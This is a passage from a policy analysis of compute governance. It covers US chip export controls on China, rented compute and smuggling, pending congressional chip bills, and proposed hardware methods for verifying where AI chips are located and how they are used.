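Cloud records would also be of limited use for monitoring the best-known developers that rent compute. OpenAI has so much capacity on long contracts that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would barely change its total bill. A regulator could still use the records to check whether a developer's declared compute figure was plausible, but they would be most useful for finding a company that nobody knew was training large models.

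### What the United States proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. It drew on Biden's 2023 order on AI and on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their addresses, payments and internet connections. They would also have had 15 days to report a foreign customer who trained a large model that could aid cyberattacks. They would not have had to report an American customer who trained the same model, so the rule was more useful against foreign rivals than for overseeing AI in general.

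In September 2024, the department proposed a second rule, which would have required developers and owners of large computing clusters in the United States to report every quarter if they planned to train a model above 10^26 FLOP or acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Such a cluster needs about 100,000 H100s and could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in roughly a month. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that this kind of threshold applies to possessing hardware, which companies can use to run models as well as train them. The cluster threshold would therefore have covered some of the inference that a training compute threshold misses.

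The Biden administration finalized neither rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order, which contained the instructions behind the developer reports and the AI part of the cloud rule. He left the 2021 order on customer identity in place. In November 2026, the government addressed rented compute again, this time through export law, by requiring a licence for AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

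## What have chip export controls achieved?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, in the largest trial of compute governance so far. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has changed the restrictions nearly every year. The latest step is the licence requirement of November 2026.

Chip export controls aim at national advantage more than safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, justifies it on national security grounds and mentions American leadership in computing. The original version of U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill to tighten the controls, would have required officials to certify before each sale that it would not harm America's lead over the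 buyer's country in total processing power. None of the rules depends on whether the buyer tests its models or can control its agents, and American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls therefore provide evidence on whether a government can keep compute away from somebody, but much less on whether it could use compute to make developers more careful.

### How the limits work

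BIS had to describe an AI chip in numbers. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on essentially this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Sellers needed a licence to send such a chip to China, which BIS would normally refuse. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia slowed the links on its best chips to 400 gigabytes per second and kept selling them there. One, the H800, did AI arithmetic as fast as an H100.

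On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and added a measure called performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence regardless of link speed. So did some weaker chips, for example those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS added the density limits to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 were just below the 2,400 and 3.2 limits.

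| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it reads from its memory faster. Memory speed matters for inference because a chip has to reread the model's active parameters for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The 2023 limits therefore kept China from buying good training chips but still let it buy a good inference chip, about a year before reasoning models raised the demand for inference.

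In December 2024 the Biden administration also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries could each have bought only about 50,000 H100s over three years, with some exceptions. Industry and several allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

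### The H20 and H200 reversals

The new administration also banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again a few months later (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). China then told its companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for a better chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from AMD, both better than the chips the United States had offered before. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export these chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The seller has to certify, among other things, that its Chinese customer screens users to keep the military from using the chips. Sales of each chip to China can't exceed half of its American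 sales, and the US Treasury collects a 25% tariff. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, objected that chips can change hands once they are in China and that the certifications would be hard to verify.

Khawam reports that the limit would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. That would have almost doubled the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. China probably received far fewer, because both governments held up approvals. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China in its latest quarter.

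### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy if the data centre was outside China. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre begins to serve such customers after receiving the chips.

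"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, which is not very much:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule counts chips together when their data centres work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large order between them. Operators that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

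The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, a year and a half after the government decided not to enforce it.

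### Fast to write, fast to reverse

All of these rules took effect far sooner after publication than AI statutes usually do.

| Measure | Published | Duties began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limits on AI chips | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | Nvidia redesigned its chips; BIS changed the limits a year later |
| Density limits | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | They remain the basis of the controls |
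| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | Due on 15 May 2025 | The government dropped it on 13 May |
| H20 ban | April 2025 | At once | The government reversed it in July 2025 |
| Case-by-case H200 licences | January 2026 | January 2026 | Nvidia had stopped these sales by December |
| Remote access rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | The public can comment until 19 January 2027 |

The remote access rule took three days to go from publication to taking effect, and the 2023 limits took one month. By comparison, the EU's rules on general-purpose models took 64 months and California's SB 53 took about a year. BIS can move this quickly because Congress has already passed the legislation it relies on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department write export rules without first publishing a draft for comment, and it protects those rules from most court challenges.

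The comparison makes the chip rules look slightly faster than they are, because it leaves out the months officials spend drafting before anyone outside government sees a text, and the time a known gap stays open. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad for four years after the first controls, although the rule that addressed this took effect three days after BIS published it.

Reversals were also quick. The H20 ban lasted about three months, and the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn after four, before it ever applied. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion because of H20s it couldn't sell, then got permission to sell the chip that summer. Companies and foreign governments plan data centres years ahead, so they can't rely much on rules that may last only months. A president who can withdraw a rule in a day can also offer to do so in trade talks. Khawam notes that the United States had long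 treated its security controls as non-negotiable, but that the Trump administration made them part of trade policy. Controls that depend on the state of trade talks are a weak basis for safety rules, which have to stay in place when relations improve.

### China's share of compute

The controls have probably kept a lot of compute out of China. Before the October 2023 rule, China and a few other restricted countries accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. China's share of the world's AI compute has since been well below that, at about 5%, or about 12% counting smuggled and rented chips. The drop isn't all due to the controls, since American companies have spent far more on AI compute than expected and Beijing has discouraged some purchases.

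Although the estimates of a twentieth and an eighth come from different sources and may not be fully comparable, the difference between them suggests that Chinese companies get more than half of their compute through rental abroad or smuggling. If so, the remote access rule could matter more than any change to the limits on chips.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The controls' effect on Chinese models is smaller and harder to measure. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

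Some arithmetic helps to judge this figure. If the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor of g each year, and one country has r times as much compute as another, the second country reaches any given scale later by

ln r ÷ ln g years

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has access to an eighth, so r, the ratio between them, is roughly 6. With g = 5, the delay should be about 1.1 years, or 13 months. A delay of seven months would correspond to a ratio of only 2.6. Either Chinese developers get more out of their chips, or they benefit from American progress through means such as published research and distillation. The calculation is crude because it compares whole countries, while a single company trains each model. American laboratories also withhold some of their strongest models, so the true gap may be longer than the one between public models.

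The controls both failed and worked in the case of DeepSeek. The company trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first rule. Its engineers reserved part of each chip to manage the slowed links, and V3 still matched leading American models on many tests. The H800 had been legal to export until late 2023, so V3 is better evidence of the mistake in the 2022 limits than of a failure of chip controls in general, though some people took it as proof that controls don't work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips.

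Other Chinese developers have said much the same. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, mainly because Chinese companies lack compute. Another Chinese scientist said the gap with the United States might be widening. Khawam took both remarks from congressional testimony by Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who favours strict controls, so they may not be typical. Still, Chinese scientists have little obvious reason to exaggerate their country's weakness in public, except perhaps to win more government support.

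The newest evidence concerns Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. The Business Times reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the company expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. The report relied on unnamed sources and describes a fear, so it doesn't yet show that the controls have slowed releases. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals keep releasing models at the same pace through 2027, the remote access rule will have done less than its supporters hope.

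It is also early to judge the controls as a whole. Chinese companies could buy chips as good as the H800 until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and a chip stays useful for several years. So China has had only a short period with neither good new imports nor large stocks of recent chips.

### Did the controls strengthen Huawei?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the lost sales had gone to Chinese rivals and encouraged China's government to support them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the H200 sales with a similar argument. He argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which gives the United States some influence, than for China to build a complete industry of its own.

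Chinese chipmakers have clearly gained customers, but it is less certain that they have gained much output, because factory capacity limits them more than demand does. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and has to make advanced chips with older ones, which is slower and wastes more silicon. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of the chips Huawei sold contained processors that TSMC had made before it discovered where they were going. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these processors, so Huawei's sales overstated how much Chinese factories could make.

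Khawam estimates that the 900,000 H200s in the January rule are about twice the expected Chinese production for 2026, so that production would equal about 450,000 H200s. Broadcom shipped that much computing capacity in Google's chips about every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's absence hardly raises Huawei's output this year. It could raise output later, because Huawei earns more, can plan on a protected market, and gets Chinese programmers used to its software. Nvidia's argument is therefore strongest over five or ten years. But it depends on China slowing its own efforts if it could buy American chips, and the evidence for that is weak. China already had a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20 again, the government told them not to. In January 2026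 Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor association, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

Nvidia has an obvious interest in the export controls, as do Huawei's critics at competing American AI companies. Claims about production are easier to test than claims about motives. Supporters of the controls would have reason to worry if Chinese factories began to double their output every year without new foreign equipment.

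### Diverted chips

Some restricted chips have reached China anyway. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because people outside the trade can see little of it. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could support four simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. In practice, the chips went to many buyers, some of whom had only a few servers.

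In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that the three, including a co-founder of the company, were charged with smuggling servers to China. Prosecutors put the servers' total value at about $2.5 billion. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that would be roughly 67,000 chips, or half of the think tank's middle estimate for a whole year. These are allegations, and an indictment doesn't establish how many of the servers reached China.

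A separate federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Huang told reporters in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. According to Faisal, he acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls without making them pointless. Buyers of smuggled chips pay more, can't easily get repairs, and have trouble assembling tens of thousands in one place. And 140,000 chips a year is small next to the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. But a developer doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to train a dangerous model, so a leak too small to erase a national lead could still defeat controls meant to keep every developer below some limit.

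### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

Congress is now trying to put some of these controls into statute. The annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes three chip bills. One, the Chip Security Act, covers tracking chips after they are sold, and the other two cover what companies may sell.

The AI Overwatch Act began as a response to the H200 decision. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, and the committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. That version would have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The version in the defence bill would ban them for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026,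 the ban could end in June 2028, more than four years after Nvidia announced the Blackwell design.

For less powerful chips such as the H200, the Act copies the American procedure for arms sales. The government must notify Congress before it approves a licence, and Congress then has 30 days to pass a resolution against the sale. The president can veto the resolution, so blocking a sale would in practice take two-thirds of both chambers. Khawam counts about 300 such resolutions on arms sales over 50 years, none of which stopped a sale. The Blackwell ban is therefore the part of the Act that would bind a president who disagreed. Notifying Congress can still have an effect, because officials often drop or change an arms sale when a senior member of Congress objects privately.

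Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the Act would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to rented chips. BIS introduced such a requirement in November, so the Act would mainly prevent a later administration from simply withdrawing it.

The MATCH Act would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones. If they missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The version that senators introduced named five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei, and would have cut off equipment, repairs and technical help to all their factories, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

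It could do so through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that all the machines in question, including ASML's, contain American technology. A company that ignored the rule could face fines or lose access to American parts. In earlier rounds of controls, the United States tightened its own first and gave the Dutch and Japanese time to follow.

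Negotiators softened the bill before it reached the defence package. The earlier text banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised text would allow it with American permission. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the bill would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy today. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill raises serious questions for America's relations with its European allies. Those allies control steps in the supply chain that the United States can't easily replace, so a dispute could lose it cooperation worth more than the extra controls.

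The House first passed the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, mainly because Democrats opposed the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier. China objected to the chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In early December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the chip measures to the bill.

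House leaders released the final text of the defence bill on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The measures are not yet law because both chambers still have to vote on the text and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

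### Why chips and not models?

Congress has failed for two years to agree on a general AI law, but most of its leaders now support binding limits on AI chips. The defence bill alone doesn't explain this support, because supporters of preemption and of the GAIN AI Act both tried to use the same bill in 2025 and failed. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the final text.

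A more important difference is that no state has its own export policy, because the Constitution leaves exports to Congress. The dispute over AI models is largely about which state laws a federal standard would displace, and that question doesn't arise for exports. BIS also already had staff, powers and a formula for measuring chips, so Congress could debate a numerical threshold without creating a regulator or defining frontier AI.

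The industry is also divided over export controls, which helps their supporters. Nvidia and AMD lose sales to China under strict controls, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. AI developers have the most to lose from rules on AI models, however, and many have lobbied against strict ones.

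Legislators can support chip export controls without agreeing about AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI could escape human control can vote for them, and so can someone who only wants American companies to win. The two parties have competed to be tougher. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats pressing the president on the controls in September, while Republicans wrote the Overwatch Act against their own administration's wishes.

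The smuggling charges and the hearing with Huang also helped, because they provided public evidence of harm and gave Congress a reason to act just as it was finishing the defence bill. The hacking incidents of July 2026 gave Congress a similar reason to act on the FRONTIER Act, but that bill stayed in committee. A scandal therefore seems to help most when the parties already agree on the remedy.

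This agreement may not carry over to using chip controls for safety. The current controls burden Chinese buyers, two American chip designers and foreign equipment makers. A law that let chipmakers sell only to developers with adequate safeguards would also place duties on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and would bring back most of the disputes that have held up the federal AI bills.

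## Can a chip prove where it is and what it is used for?

Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro smuggling case fooled inspectors with dummy servers. They say the real machines had already gone to China, so the defendants set up non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the case to argue that inspectors should test whether equipment works in addition to reading its labels. A check that required a response from the chip itself would have exposed the dummies at once.

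### Turning a delay into a distance

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the exchange:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. Nvidia's recent AI chips already have one.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
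3. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures the time the reply took.
5. Servers in other places repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere that fits all the delays.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. So:

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

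A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km and can't be in China.

The actual distance is usually well below this maximum because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 100 km away might be connected by 150 km of cable, which takes a signal 1.5 milliseconds to travel there and back. If equipment and signing add half a millisecond, the total is 2 milliseconds and the formula gives a maximum of 200 km, twice the true distance. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the error, but not the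 part caused by the cable's indirect route.

Published accuracy figures for location checks differ partly because one is a best case and another is a median. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km).

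That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It is less reliable for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, unless a landmark server is nearby. Even at its most precise, the method can't distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

### How someone could fake a location

Adding delay to a reply only makes a chip look farther away, which would draw attention to it. To pass the test from abroad, a smuggler needs replies that arrive sooner than the regulator expects. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines could achieve this. They would work if the regulator had based its distances on ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than light in a straight fibre. A cautious regulator could instead assume the highest speed physics allows, about 300 km per millisecond, which no private line could beat. A one-millisecond round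 trip would then mean that the chip is within 150 km.

This doesn't help if someone takes over a landmark server or extracts a chip's secret key. With the key, a decoy could stay behind and answer the challenges while the real chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which a smuggler has.

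One proposal is to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. A program makes many parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. A server sends a number that changes the race, so the chip's owner can't reuse an old answer. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer runs the program on it with many such numbers and stores the results for comparison.

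Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s, with two such numbers and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But they did not test thousands of chips, or retest the same chips after a move or a change in temperature. They also have not shown that it is impossible to simulate a chip well enough to fake its answer.

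Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the distance test depends on milliseconds. A 0.1% variation in running time would be 2.9 milliseconds, which corresponds to 290 km. A 1% variation could hide a move from Singapore to Hainan. A smuggler could also hide a move by finding a way to run the program slightly faster. The test is good evidence that chips have usable fingerprints, but not yet that fingerprints can secure a location check.

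### Delay checks compared with inspections

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the CSET researchers who compared five kinds of location check. The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and delay checks found at least as many smuggled chips per dollar as inspections in every one.

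Delay checks are cheap because most of the work is in software. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could achieve good accuracy worldwide, so the upper figure allows about $25,000 a year for each. The H20 ban alone cost Nvidia far more than these checks would. But the checks can't track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and connected to a network.

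For those who don't trust the chip's electronics, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random recalls. The government picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. If a fraction f of a buyer's chips has gone to China and the government recalls k of them, the chance of catching at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^k

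If a tenth of the chips were missing, recalling 30 would reveal the problem 96% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the same recall would reveal it 26% of the time, and the government would need to recall about 300 chips for a 95% chance. An owner of 10,000 chips could still manage that, since data centres already replace faulty ones.

Avellar and Grunewald rate recalls as highly effective, while CSET thinks checks by mail are not secure enough. Both have a point. An owner could move a serial number from one chip to another, so a recall is more convincing if embassy staff also switch the chip on and test its key. Few embassies have the equipment or training for that.

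### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which was optional for customers. It monitors the health of their chips and verifies each chip's identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses both data from the servers and communication delays.

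On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. These are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records will support audits by BIS, the export control agency. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chips the rule covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

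Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If all of them were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Signed proof of a chip's identity works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the software is weakest for the older chips that smugglers have already moved.

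A voluntary tool mainly attracts customers with nothing to hide. Requiring it as a condition of sale partly solves this problem, because a company that stops reporting gives Nvidia and BIS a reason to investigate. But Nvidia runs the check and also profits from each sale, so how well this works depends on how much of the data BIS can see for itself.

Some sellers worry about delays. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, called the new American requirements "another hurdle" for honest customers in an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The executive also said the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. Location checks could therefore help sales when customers would otherwise wait a long time for a licence.

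### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of the chip bills in the annual defence bill, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an opponent of the bill whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's launch of Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

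The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously that month. In Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise compares the committee's text with the original from May 2025. The deadlines became longer:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | Latest date if it became law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department requires a security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
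| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce Department requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

Rehman suspects that the industry association got the deadlines extended. Private lobbying might have led to the one-year deadline, but the association's public criticism can't have, because the deadline was already in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) in July 2025, eight months before that criticism.

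Avellar and Grunewald think companies could implement delay checks in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years for checks that would have to work against an uncooperative state. A basic version seems possible in less than a year, since Nvidia already has the software. A four-year wait for stronger mechanisms is harder to defend because frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year.

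Rehman's other criticism is more serious. The committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" on-site audits, instead of requiring delay checks. If owners know when the auditors are coming, they can bring in borrowed chips or set up dummies, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations. It could also create a register of the location and user of every exported chip, which the text allows but doesn't require.

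A chip can also stay where it should be while a Chinese company rents it over the internet, and rental may be as large a source of compute for China as smuggling. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can't tell these cases apart. An amendment filed in June 2026 and published by the U.S. House of Representatives would have the department study ways to detect illegal access as well as diversion.

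### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets somebody disable it remotely. In August 2025 Nvidia denied that its chips contain either one and opposed adding them, because hackers would find and use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). China's internet regulator had recently summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors. The American Bazaar links the summons to US calls for chip tracking.

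The questioning may have been partly a pretext for keeping the H20 out of China. But it shows that foreign governments can cite American tracking rules as a reason to avoid American chips, although most buyers have few alternatives for now.

Nvidia's objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. To check location, a landmark server sends the chip a query and times the reply. It doesn't need to read the owner's data or give the chip any other command. The Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) recalls as a warning, was different because it was designed to give officials access to private data.

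New firmware can still contain mistakes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate government and military chips or disable them. Companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw would put American users at risk too. Chipmakers could limit this danger by publishing the code for outside testing and leaving the feature off in chips sold in the United States. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the bill to the defence package leaves too little time to debate such risks.

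Supporters reply that the bill prohibits kill switches, but the wording that the CAIS Action Fund quotes only rules out reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) This prevents the Commerce Department from citing the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from building one. An explicit ban would answer the critics better, although it would also rule out some of the stronger designs that researchers have proposed.

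### From location to use

The checks on use that could start within a year don't involve the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known business, though they rate this check as not very effective. They also suggest having auditors examine how much compute a cloud company supplies to each customer. A chip that recorded its own work could give more direct evidence.

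**Signed usage records.** The chip would count its operations and the data it exchanged with other chips, then sign the totals with its key. It could also periodically sign a short fingerprint of the model's parameters without revealing the parameters. A regulator could add up the records from every chip in a cluster and compare the total with the compute the developer declared. This would address the main weakness of the EU and American thresholds, which rely on developers' own figures.

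Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that built-in records offer the clearest view of what chips are doing, but find unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. For example, an owner might replace the firmware with an older version that keeps no records. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it too weak and says new chips may be necessary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another way to gather evidence that the owner can't alter, by recording what goes into and out of a cluster. This would not find undeclared chips, and people would still have to decide which uses to allow.

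Even perfect records would show only the kind and amount of work, not what a model's agents were doing.

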